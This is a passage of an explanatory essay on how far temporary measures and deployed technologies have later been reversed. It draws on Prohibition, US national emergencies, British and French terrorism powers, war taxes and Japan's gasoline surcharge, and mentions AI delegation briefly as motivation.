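# Whether temporary arrangements and deployed technologies could later be reversed: the historical evidence

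## What counts as reversing a decision

Reversibility is the extent to which people can end an arrangement or a technology after it has taken effect and return to something like their starting position. People often argue that a decision made under uncertainty is safer if it can be revisited later. Legislatures put expiry dates on emergency laws, for example, and finance ministers introduce taxes for the length of a war. The prospect of a later review makes a decision easier to accept, but whether it should depends on what happened when past decisions came up for review. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments are handing AI systems tasks and decisions that people used to handle themselves. How cautious they need to be depends partly on whether people could take those tasks and decisions back.

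### Four senses of reversal

Ending an arrangement can mean any of four things. *Repeal* removes the legal permission or obligation. *Cessation* means that the practice or use stops. *Restoration* brings back the ability or arrangement that existed before, and *remediation* undoes the effects that built up in the meantime.

Suppose a county licenses a quarry on farmland and later wants to reverse the decision. It could repeal the licence, stop the digging, restore the farm or remedy the damage, and it could succeed at any one of these without the others. Repealing the licence can take an afternoon, but digging may continue illegally for months, or may have stopped years earlier because the stone ran out. Restoration would mean a working farm on the site, with soil and someone who knows how to farm it. Remediation would mean clean water in the wells that the quarry fouled.

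Reversals also differ in delay, burden and residue. Delay is the time a reversal takes. Its starting point must be stated, because counting from the day an arrangement began gives a different answer from counting from the day its harm became known. Burden is what people spend, lose or suffer in making the change, including any harm the reversal itself causes. Residue is the effects that remain after use has stopped.

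Having the power to reverse something is also different from using it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government can have the experts, staff and authority to end a practice but never build the political support. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes a similar point about rulers who could change the society they govern but will not. For people living under such an arrangement, it lasts as long as one that nobody can change.

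### US Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the making, sale and transport of intoxicating drink. The states ratified it in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. Its supporters expected the ban to last because they thought that drinkers with settled habits would die off while a new generation grew up sober, as the historian J. S. Blocker recounts in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, Skeptic's reprint of his 2006 article.

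Only another amendment can undo an amendment, and that takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which at the time meant 36 of 48. Thirteen states could therefore block the repeal of Prohibition. According to Kyvig's *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979), Archibald Stevenson, a New York lawyer who opposed the ban, calculated that the thirteen smallest states together had about five million people in 1920, fewer than New York City. He compared the amending process to "the ratchet on a cog wheel". The union leader Samuel Gompers, another opponent, called repeal "utterly hopeless". Senator Morris Sheppard, a supporter of the ban who had helped to write the amendment, said repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Time's *Humming Bird to Mars* recalled this boast in 1933, just after Sheppard's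 home state of Texas voted for repeal.

Public support for repeal grew before Congress acted. In polls by the magazine *Literary Digest*, it rose from 20.6% in 1922 to 40.4% in May 1930, according to a chapter of Kyvig's book in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The sampling may have been biased, but the state-by-state results ended the belief that thirteen states were safely dry. Blocker attributes the rest of the change to the Depression. Voters had elected Herbert Hoover, a defender of the ban, in 1928, but four years later they wanted the jobs and tax revenue that legal drink would bring. Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment on February 20, 1933, and conventions in 36 states had approved it by December 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3* (2023). Nationwide Prohibition had lasted just under 14 years.

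The formal rules for repealing Prohibition were the same in 1933 as in 1923. Congress sent the repeal to specially elected conventions, which may have helped it get around a temperance lobby that was still strong in state legislatures, but the Constitution had always allowed this method.

The campaign for beer shows even more clearly that a power to reverse a decision may go unused. Because repeal of Prohibition looked impossible, many opponents campaigned instead to change the legal definition of "intoxicating" to allow weak beer, which needed only an ordinary majority in Congress. Fifty-nine congressmen introduced identical bills for this in 1924 and got a hearing, but the bills did not become law. Congress finally legalised beer of 3.2% alcohol on March 22, 1933, a month after it had sent the repeal amendment to the states. Although changing the definition was legally easier than repeal,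 both had waited for the same shift in opinion. The legal difficulty of repeal still mattered because it discouraged people from trying. In 1922 the main repeal association ranked repeal third among its aims.

Federal repeal of Prohibition was complete in a day, but in practice the ban ended more gradually. Drinking had already rebounded during the ban, from 1921 onwards, to about two-thirds of its earlier level, according to Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work*. New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left the policing to federal agents. The last statewide prohibition ended only in 1966, and about a tenth of US counties still forbid the sale of alcohol, according to *Legalise it*, a VoxEU article by David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka.

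Restoration was partial. The figures below come from a history of American brewing by the economist Martin Stack.

| Year | Breweries | Output (million barrels) | Beer per head (gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 1,345 | 59.8 | 18.7 |
| 1934 | 756 | 37.7 | 7.9 |
| 1940 | 684 | 54.9 | 12.5 |
| 1980 | 101 | 188.4 | 23.1 |

Total beer output was close to its pre-Prohibition level by 1937, but the local breweries that had once competed successfully with the national firms never recovered. Prohibition was not the only cause, because the number of breweries had been falling since the 1870s, but it helped determine which ones survived. Anheuser-Busch, Pabst and other large firms spent the 1920s making "near beer", which had almost no alcohol. It sold poorly, but making it kept their brewers in practice, and the firms bought trucks and bottling machinery that proved valuable after repeal. Owners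 who expected the ban to last had sold their equipment, often at a heavy loss. According to Brooks (2015), *Number Of American Breweries Reaches Historic High*, the number of breweries did not pass its 1873 peak of 4,131 until 2015.

The saloon did not come back after Prohibition, and that was largely deliberate. The repeal association had campaigned under the slogan "Beers and Light Wines NOW: But no Saloons EVER". President Roosevelt asked the states not to let saloons return, and new laws stopped brewers from owning bars. So a reversal can succeed without fully restoring the earlier state of affairs, because people may want only part of it back.

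The ban's longest-lasting effect was on drinking habits. Jacks and colleagues estimate that alcohol consumption per head fell by 63% between 1910 and 1934, and it did not return to its 1910 level until 1973. The size of the drop is doubtful, because the estimate relies on recorded sales when bootleg liquor was still around in 1934, and because the Depression had left people with less to spend. It is harder to explain in these ways why drinking stayed below its old peak through the prosperous 1950s and 1960s. Blocker takes this as evidence that the ban had formed lasting habits. A prohibitionist would count this effect as a success, and nobody tried to undo it.

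Jacks and colleagues compared counties that allowed alcohol sales after 1933 with counties that did not, and attributed 4,493 additional infant deaths a year to the repeal of Prohibition. They also estimated, more roughly, that repeal prevented 3,418 deaths a year in cities from homicide and accidents, including poisonings. Counties chose their own status, so other differences between them could account for part of either figure. Still, reversing a policy can hurt people whom the original measure had protected.

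### Collingridge's dilemma

The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment before Congress had defined "intoxicating". Many supporters, and the brewers, assumed that moderate beer would stay legal. The Volstead Act then set the limit at half of one percent alcohol, and by that time changing the amendment itself required ratification by 36 states. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described the same predicament for technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

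Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a technology show only when people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it. The same steps make it expensive to remove, so removal becomes more expensive while people wait for better evidence.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised choosing technologies partly by how well people could cope if the choice proved wrong. He called a decision "corrigible", or easy to correct, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. The "control cost" was his term for the cost of applying the remedy. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. He also favoured keeping several technical options available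 at once and using many small units instead of a few very large ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in projects as different as high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. The disadvantage of his advice is that big, specialised systems are often cheaper to run as long as they turn out to be the right choice.

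Some critics objected that Collingridge treated technology and society as separate things, with society steering technology from outside. He replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its institutions. Genus and Stirling raise an objection that is more serious here. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say over it, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger interests. A technology with low control costs can still stay in place for decades because those who would have to change it profit from it.

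### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists have a more general explanation of why late changes are harder than early ones. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Puffert points out in *Path dependence* that a choice made for temporary reasons can then long outlast those reasons. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a simple example. The first line in a region can use almost any gauge. The next line has good reason to copy it so that trains can run on both lines. After fifty lines have done so, a better gauge is of little use to anyone who adopts it alone.

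Lock-in is the state in which switching costs keep an option in use even when users would prefer another. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how lock-in can arise by chance when two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose some users value technology A at ten points more than B, others value B at ten points more than A, and each existing user of a technology adds one point to its value. If more of B's supporters happen to arrive early and B gets more than ten users ahead, everyone who arrives later will choose B, including those who would otherwise prefer A, so B's lead can only grow. The technology that wins may not be the one that would have served people best.

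Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside models. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets stay with a wrong choice when people know it is wrong and could correct it. If switching would cost more than it gained, staying put is sensible, however regrettable the history behind it. Lock-in leaves a mistake uncorrected only when the gain from switching would exceed the cost and people still fail to switch because none of them can do so alone. A product's long survival does not show which of these has occurred, and the product may also have survived because people like it.

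### Why famous cases cannot give a frequency

Prohibition is also an unusual case. It is famous because the Eighteenth Amendment is the only one the United States has ever repealed, which is also a reason to be careful with the example. Iceland, Finland, Norway, Russia and several Canadian provinces adopted prohibition in the early twentieth century too. Those bans also ended, but few people elsewhere have heard of them.

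Selection bias is the error that arises when a case's outcome is related to whether people notice it. With temporary measures, it usually leads people to overlook the ones that ended on time. Writers are more likely to mention a wartime tax that people still pay eighty years later than one that lapsed on schedule. Suppose a country passes 100 temporary measures, of which 90 end as promised and 10 become permanent. If people remember eight of the permanent ones and nine of the others, almost half of the measures they remember will be permanent, even though only a tenth of all the measures became permanent.

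Adding more famous examples does not help us estimate how often reversals happen, because they were chosen in the same way. An estimate of frequency has to start from a list compiled without regard to the outcome, such as every law that a legislature passed with an expiry date over a given period. Single cases can still show how a reversal works or where it stalls, and one is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen, as the repeal of Prohibition refuted Senator Sheppard's.

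## Emergency powers that their holders can renew

Many temporary powers have an expiry date, but the official who holds an emergency power often decides whether to extend it. A well-documented example is the US system under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Congress passed to stop emergencies from continuing unnoticed.

### How the National Emergencies Act works

In 1973 President Nixon threatened to use a Civil War-era emergency law to continue military operations in Cambodia if Congress refused to fund them, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). A Senate committee then found that federal statutes gave presidents more than 470 emergency powers. It also found four emergencies still in effect, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. One dated from the 1933 bank crisis, President Truman had declared another, and Nixon had declared the other two.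 The 1976 Act ended all four and set a procedure for new ones.

To declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, a US president sends Congress a proclamation and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act grants no powers itself, so the president must name the other laws he intends to use, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. The Act also doesn't define an emergency. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which requires no one else's approval. Both houses of Congress must consider every six months whether to end the emergency, but they have hardly ever done so.

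Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions skip that last step, so Congress had to amend the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) write in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a report for Congress, that this made ending an emergency significantly harder. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president with 34 reliable supporters among the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force throughout his time in office.

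President Trump kept his border emergency in force even though majorities in both houses of Congress voted to end it. He declared it in February 2019 to get money for a border wall that, as *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes, Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. The Senate voted 59 to 41 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. President Biden ended the emergency on January 20, 2021, his first day in office, though the wall built in the meantime is still there. Trump declared a new emergency on his first day back, exactly four years later.

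Congress passed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, and Biden signed it on April 10, 2023, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Congress can do when a president wants to keep his powers.

### How many emergencies have ended

*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, covers 91 declarations up to June 2026. It includes largely forgotten emergencies, so it avoids the selection bias of looking only at famous cases. The table below sorts the declarations by the list's status notes.

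| Declared | Total | Ended | In force, June 2026 | No renewal or ending listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1999 | 28 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| 2000–2009 | 17 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| 2010–2019 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 2020–June 2026 | 28 | 3 | 17 | 8 |
| All | 91 | 34 | 47 | 10 |

Two of the 47, concerning Ethiopia and Hong Kong, have since ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026). The total is still well above the 30 that the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported in February of that year.

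Older emergencies have had more time to end, so it is fairer to compare emergencies at the same age. Of the 28 that presidents declared before 2000, 16 ended within ten years, compared with two of the 17 declared in the following decade. The earlier figure overstates how often emergency powers lapsed, because in at least four of those 16 cases a new emergency order covered the same subject. Similarly, in 2012 President Obama declared a new emergency over Russian uranium a year before the old one expired.

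Some emergencies seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. The Brennan Center found no renewal or formal ending of the 2009 swine flu emergency. It also noted that one of the two Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

The other Iran emergency is the oldest still in force. President Carter declared it on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and the government has renewed it every year since. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The latest notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), extends the emergency into its 48th year. Its stated reasons are that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that settled the hostage crisis. Iran's missiles and support for armed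 groups fall under the 1995 emergency, which the White House renewed separately in March 2026.

### Are these emergencies only a way to impose sanctions?

One objection to these figures is that many of the long emergencies are emergencies in name only. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets presidents block property and restrict trade, but only after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. A president who wants to freeze a foreign warlord's assets has to declare one, and it lasts as long as the policy does. The Congressional Research Service reports that most of the emergencies now in force support sanctions of this kind. In a 2025 update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 IEEPA emergencies, of which 46 were continuing, and found that they often last nearly a decade.

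The objection is largely right. Sanctions emergencies often end when circumstances abroad change, as happened with South Africa in 1991 and Liberia in 2015. Domestic emergencies have mostly been short. The Hurricane Katrina emergency lasted two months, the first border emergency lasted just under two years, and the Covid-19 emergency lasted three years. Two more, over energy and the border, date only from January 2025.

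The main exception is the emergency that President George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He used it to call up military reservists, not to impose sanctions. Trump renewed it in September 2026 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Presidents have also used IEEPA for purposes other than sanctions. When the law behind US export controls lapsed in 2001, Bush declared an emergency to keep the controls in force. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency.

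### What courts can reverse

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no president had done before. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then set a baseline tariff of 10% on imports from all trading partners and rates of up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

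Trump issued an order ending the IEEPA tariffs the same day. He also turned to a different law, the Trade Act of 1974, which allows import duties for 150 days unless Congress extends them. In March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency. The ruling ended one use of the power more than ten months after the trade-deficit declaration, but the emergency remained available for other uses.

Goitein, of the Brennan Center, sees the same pattern in all four recent Supreme Court cases on Trump's actions during declared emergencies, according to a column in The Nation (2026). Each time, the Court ruled that the law he relied on did not give him the power he claimed, and it did not examine whether the emergency was real. The administration had argued in the tariff litigation that judges could not review that question. One appeals judge asked about the law's supposed limits, "If they're not reviewable,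 how are they limits?" So far, courts have been able to stop a president who exceeds the emergency laws, but they have done little to stop one from repeatedly renewing an emergency within those laws.

A bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it, so opponents would no longer need two-thirds of each house to end one. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026), a law professor who helped bring one of the tariff cases, urged Congress in November to start passing limits.

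### Emergency rules that became ordinary law

Requiring a legislature to approve renewals does not guarantee that emergency powers will end. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, called the powers draconian. They were to expire after six months unless he renewed them with Parliament's approval. He and his successors did so repeatedly, and Parliament passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent but left out the power to ban people from Great Britain.

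France followed a similar course in two years. The government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015. French law requires parliament's approval to extend an emergency beyond twelve days. Parliament extended this one six times, and it ended on November 1, 2017. Two days earlier, a new statute had added versions of the main emergency powers to ordinary law, including powers to search houses, restrict suspects' movements and close places of worship.

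The new French powers were milder. A judge now had to approve house searches in advance, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. The new powers were also due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the date and then, in July 2021, made them permanent. The legal state of emergency had ended after two years, so a list of emergencies would count it as over, but many of its practices continued. Historians of government growth call such a partial retreat after a crisis a ratchet effect.

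### Emergencies that ended

Britain abolished its wartime identity cards completely, but only more than six years after the war ended in 1945. The National Registration Act 1939 was to remain in force until the government declared the emergency over, so the government that used the cards also controlled when they would end. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The High Court upheld his conviction because the Act was still in force, but Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, said that routine demands for the card turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952. The National Health Service continued to use the cards' numbers as patient numbers for decades.

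The Covid-19 pandemic produced far more emergencies, with 99 governments declaring one in the spring of 2020 alone. Most ended within about three years, some on a fixed date and others by government decision. Italy's ended in March 2022, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired the same month. The restrictions had burdened almost everyone, including voters who supported the government, and their purpose became harder to defend as vaccines spread. Terrorism powers, by contrast, mainly affect a small number of suspects, and no government can show that the threat is over. Hungary's pandemic emergency also ended in 2022, but emergency rule continued because the government had already declared another emergency over the war in Ukraine, which again allowed it to rule by decree.

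### What the cross-national studies measure

In *Autocratization by Decree*, the best-known cross-country study of emergencies, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a yearly risk of 4% in normal times, for instance, would become 7% in an emergency. It is uncertain whether emergencies themselves raise the risk, because the unrest or violence that leads a government to declare one can also damage democracy.

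The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tried to reduce this problem by studying only natural disasters, which governments do not cause. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how much power it then gained. More people died in disasters of similar size where the government gained more power, and basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for taking power. But countries with different constitutions differ in many other ways, and earlier studies disagree about whether emergency clauses restrain or encourage repression.

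Neither study measures how long emergencies last. A government can close newspapers during a three-week emergency and never let them reopen. Reversing that abuse would mean restoring the newspapers, not just ending the emergency. The 1979 Iran emergency, by contrast, has had little effect on most Americans in 47 years.

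## Taxes introduced for a war or a fixed period

Most people notice a tax, unlike a sanctions emergency, so those who pay a temporary tax have a reason to insist that it end. People who benefit from a temporary tax cut likewise have a reason to want it renewed. The British income tax ended twice before it became permanent, despite the common saying that temporary taxes never end. Wilson, in *On this day 1799*, uses that tax as his example when he compares governments that have found a new tax to man-eating tigers, which "cross a line and can never come back".

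### The British income tax, 1799 to 1816

Prime Minister William Pitt introduced the income tax in January 1799 to pay for the war with revolutionary France. It applied to incomes above £60 a year and reached 10% on those above £200. Pitt hoped to raise £10 million in the first year, but evasion was widespread and he got just under £6 million, about a quarter of the government's revenue. His successor, Henry Addington, repealed the tax in 1802 during a brief peace. Pitt had pledged future receipts from the tax to the holders of £56 million of government debt. Addington therefore replaced the tax with about £5 million a year of permanent taxes, according to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's later account in Hansard's *Petitions Against the Property Tax*.

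War resumed in 1803, and Addington brought the income tax back. He sorted income into five categories and had some of the tax deducted before the income was paid. The Bank of England, for example, took the tax out of the interest it paid on government bonds. Addington's rate was half of Pitt's, but the number of taxpayers doubled and the yield rose by half, according to a National Archives history that the blog Conversable Economist quotes. The rate returned to 10% in 1806. Under that year's Act, the tax was to last until the April after a peace treaty "and no longer".

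In March 1816, nine months after Waterloo, the Chancellor, Nicholas Vansittart, asked the House of Commons to continue the income tax at half the rate. He wanted £12 million for costs left over from the war. He denied that any government had promised to end the tax with the war, and recalled that Pitt had planned to keep it for one year of peace for every year of war. An opponent replied by reading out the clause that ended with "and no longer". Another predicted that if ministers established the tax in peacetime, no member of the House would "ever see an end of it".

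Almost 400 petitions against the income tax reached the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Income tax abolished and reintroduced*. One carried the signatures of 22,000 London merchants, bankers and traders. Some of them had supported Pitt's original tax, but they hated having officials inspect their accounts and would accept it only in an emergency. Farmers and landowners petitioned too. Ministers expected to win by 40 votes, according to Law & Liberty's *Reforming a Fiscal Revolution*, but they lost the vote 238 to 201.

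The government then cut the army, the navy and the civil administration, and borrowed more. Direct taxes, including the income tax, fell from 29% of revenue in 1811–15 to 10% in 1831–35. Much of the rest came from taxes on goods that poor people also bought, such as tea, sugar and beer.

### Why the tax stayed after 1842

Nobody in Britain paid income tax for the next 26 years. Sir Robert Peel revived it in 1842, for three years, at sevenpence in the pound (just under 3%) on incomes of £150 or more. Hansard's *Income-Tax* records a petition against it from 308 Londoners, who correctly predicted that it would last much longer than three years and that the rate would rise.

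In 1816 the spending that had justified the tax was already falling. Peel, by contrast, faced deficits totalling about £7.5 million over five years without a major European war, so a peace treaty would not remove the need for money. He also argued that taxes on goods had reached their limit. According to his speech in The Spectator's *Sir Robert Peel's Financial Statement*, a recent 5% increase in customs and excise duties had raised receipts by little more than half of one percent.

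The most important difference was that Peel used the income tax to pay for lower import duties on about 750 of the 1,200 articles in the tariff. A government that later abolished the tax would have to bring back those duties or find the money elsewhere, so merchants and manufacturers who gained from cheaper imports could now lose from its abolition. The £150 threshold also spared many people who had paid the wartime tax.

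William Gladstone made the same exchange in 1853. He abolished duties on 123 articles, reduced them on another 135, and extended the income tax for seven years, after which it would "by law expire", according to the Journal of Liberal History's *William Gladstone presents his first budget as Chancellor of the Exchequer*. Britain entered the Crimean War the next year, and in 1860 Gladstone raised the rate to tenpence instead of ending the tax. He campaigned on repeal in the 1874 election and lost. Tax Adviser's *Permanently temporary* notes that Parliament must still renew the income tax every year. Without renewal the tax would lapse, but it supplies at least a quarter of the government's revenue, so Parliament would have to replace that money or cut what it pays for.

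### American war taxes

The United States levied an income tax during the Civil War and let it expire in 1872, seven years after the fighting ended. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City attributes this partly to public opinion and partly to the difficulty of working out farmers' incomes when about half the labour force worked in agriculture. Customs duties still brought in most of the government's revenue, so it could manage without the income tax, which only 0.2% of the population owed by 1870. But Congress kept the wartime taxes on alcohol and tobacco. It passed another income tax in 1894, which the Supreme Court blocked, and the tax returned permanently only after a constitutional amendment in 1913.

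The federal tax on telephone calls ended three times before it became a lasting tax. The dates below come from *The Federal Excise Tax on Telephone Service* (Talley 2005), a report for Congress.

| Introduced | Reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Spanish-American War | Repealed in 1902 |
| 1914 | Lost customs revenue after war broke out in Europe | Extended once, expired in 1916 |
| 1917 | US entry into the First World War | Repealed in 1924 |
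| 1932 | Deficits in the Depression | Made permanent in 1990 |

Congress had meant the 1932 telephone tax to last two years. In 1944 it raised the rates to 15% on local calls and 25% on most long-distance ones, with the increases due to end six months after the war. In 1947 it extended them indefinitely. From 1959 it repeatedly set a date for repeal and then postponed it, at first a year at a time. It later postponed repeal because of the Vietnam War, and then because of budget deficits. By 1982 the rate was down to 1% and repeal was due in 1985, but Congress raised the rate to 3% instead. The Treasury reported in 1987 that there was no policy reason to keep the tax, but Congress made it permanent in 1990. In 2006, after losing a series of court cases, the government stopped collecting it on long-distance calls but kept it on local service.

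Deficits explain this pattern better than the original wars do. The early telephone taxes ended when the government could do without the revenue. After 1932 the government nearly always had a shortfall when repeal came due, and a small existing tax was easy to extend. Temporary taxes do sometimes end, despite the saying that they never do, but famous cases like these don't show how often.

### How collection machinery outlasts its purpose

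Before the Second World War, the US income tax fell mainly on the well-off. Between 1940 and 1942, Congress halved the income at which a single person began to pay, from $1,000 to $500, while wages were rising. According to Tax Notes, the number of taxpayers grew sevenfold during the war, and the income tax became a mass tax.

The government could not easily collect from so many people under the old system, in which taxpayers sent in quarterly payments and settled the balance the following spring. In 1943 Congress required employers to withhold the tax from wages. It had tried withholding during the Civil War and again in the early twentieth century, and had given up both times. This time, employers were already deducting Social Security contributions from their workers' pay.

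Starting the new system was still hard. The tax bureau opposed it as too much work in wartime. Taxpayers would also have had to pay the previous year's tax and the current year's at the same time, so Congress cancelled 75% of one year's bill. But these problems arose only once. After employers and officials had the forms, staff and routines, collecting the tax for another year cost little. The revenue could be spent on anything, and it later financed the Cold War military and new social programmes.

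Congress ended some of the war taxes. In 1944 it abolished the "victory tax", a 5% levy on top of the ordinary income tax. In 1945 it abolished the excess profits tax, although this cost $2.6 billion a year in revenue. But in 1948 it raised the income tax exemption only to $600, and it kept withholding.

The British income tax shows that a working collection system is not enough to make a tax permanent. Britain had such a system in 1816, including deduction at source, but the Commons abolished the tax anyway. According to an old story, officials then burned the records, not knowing that copies existed elsewhere. The system did make the tax easier to bring back. Peel told the Commons in 1842 that in Britain "the machinery is complete", because the government still collected other direct taxes there. He exempted Ireland, which lacked that machinery, and raised its duties on spirits and legal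 documents instead. He had other reasons for exempting Ireland, including that it had not paid the wartime tax, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

### Japan's gasoline surcharge

Japan introduced a two-year surcharge on gasoline in 1974 to pay for roads. The government kept extending it, and in 2009 moved the revenue into the general budget. Drivers went on paying 25.1 yen a litre on top of the standard gasoline tax of 28.7 yen, even though the money was no longer reserved for roads.

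High fuel prices eventually ended Japan's gasoline surcharge. From 2022 the government subsidised gasoline and diesel while still taxing them. *Is the provisional gasoline tax abolition a correct decision?*, by the economist Sato, puts the cost of the subsidies at more than 8 trillion yen by 2025. Opposition parties introduced a bill to scrap the surcharge in August 2025, six ruling and opposition parties agreed on a revised version in November, and the upper house passed it unanimously. The surcharge ended on December 31, 2025, more than 51 years after it began.

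The government prepared for the change by raising the gasoline subsidy in steps until it reached 25.1 yen on December 11, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025). Prices could therefore fall gradually, and drivers had less reason to put off buying fuel until the new year.

The lost revenue was a harder problem. Ending the gasoline surcharge costs about 1 trillion yen a year, or 1.5 trillion including a similar diesel surcharge that the law abolished from April 1, 2026. The law did not name a replacement and, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Diet OKs Bill to Scrap Add-On Gasoline Tax* (2025), only urged the government to work out within about a year how to fill the gap. Sato opposed abolition partly because he feared that the loss would become permanent in a country whose public debt already exceeds 1,000 trillion yen. He also pointed out that about 40% of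 Japan's roads and bridges are more than 50 years old. The roads now needed repair, which was close to the surcharge's original purpose of funding roads.

### Do wars leave governments permanently larger?

Even if every war tax ended on time, other taxes and spending could stay higher. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs applied the ratchet effect to a government's budget as well as its powers. He argued that after a crisis, government stays larger than it would otherwise have been, partly because the crisis changes what people expect it to do.

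In 1961, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed a similar idea about public spending and called it the displacement effect. They argued that people's rough notion of how much tax is tolerable limits spending in normal times. A war makes people accept higher taxes. By the time it ends, they are used to paying more, and the government can spend the money on other things.

To illustrate either effect, suppose government spending starts at 10% of national income and would rise by one percentage point every ten years in peacetime.

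| Year | Spending without a war | Spending with a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 (last year of peace) | 11% | 11% |
| 15 (height of the war) | 11.5% | 30% |
| 20 | 12% | 16% |
| 30 | 13% | 17% |

By year 20, spending has fallen by almost half from its wartime peak, but it is four points above the old trend and stays there. Had it fallen to the trend level of 12%, there would have been no ratchet, even though spending would still have been higher than before the war. Researchers therefore have to compare spending with what it would have been without the war, which they can only estimate.

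British government spending followed the ratchet pattern after some wars but not others. Peacock and Wiseman (1961) report in *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* that it rose from 11% of national income in 1792 to 29% in 1814, but was back at 11% by 1841. Governments of the time knew that wars could raise spending permanently and tried to prevent it. After the First World War, spending did not return to its prewar share. It rose from about 13% in 1910 to 26% in 1920 and was still 24% in 1928, then reached 30% in 1938 and about 40% in 1950. Peacock and Wiseman described the result as "plateaus of ascending height". In another chapter, *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, they concluded that population, prices, employment and the direct costs of war could not fully explain the jumps.

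Later statistical tests gave the theory only partial support. In *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, Henry and Olekalns (2010) found four lasting breaks in the British spending share from 1836 onwards, only two of which coincided with major upheavals. For the United States, Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found ratchets around the Second World War in some kinds of spending, including veterans' benefits and transfers (payments such as pensions). A rise in veterans' benefits is partly a delayed cost of the war, so it is weaker evidence that voters had come to tolerate a larger state.

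In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long–Run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2011) compared Britain with Sweden from the early nineteenth century onwards. They found some signs of a ratchet in Britain, mainly after 1945, but concluded that it was not a general cause of growing government spending. Sweden is a useful comparison because it stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors.

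## Sunset clauses: laws that end unless renewed

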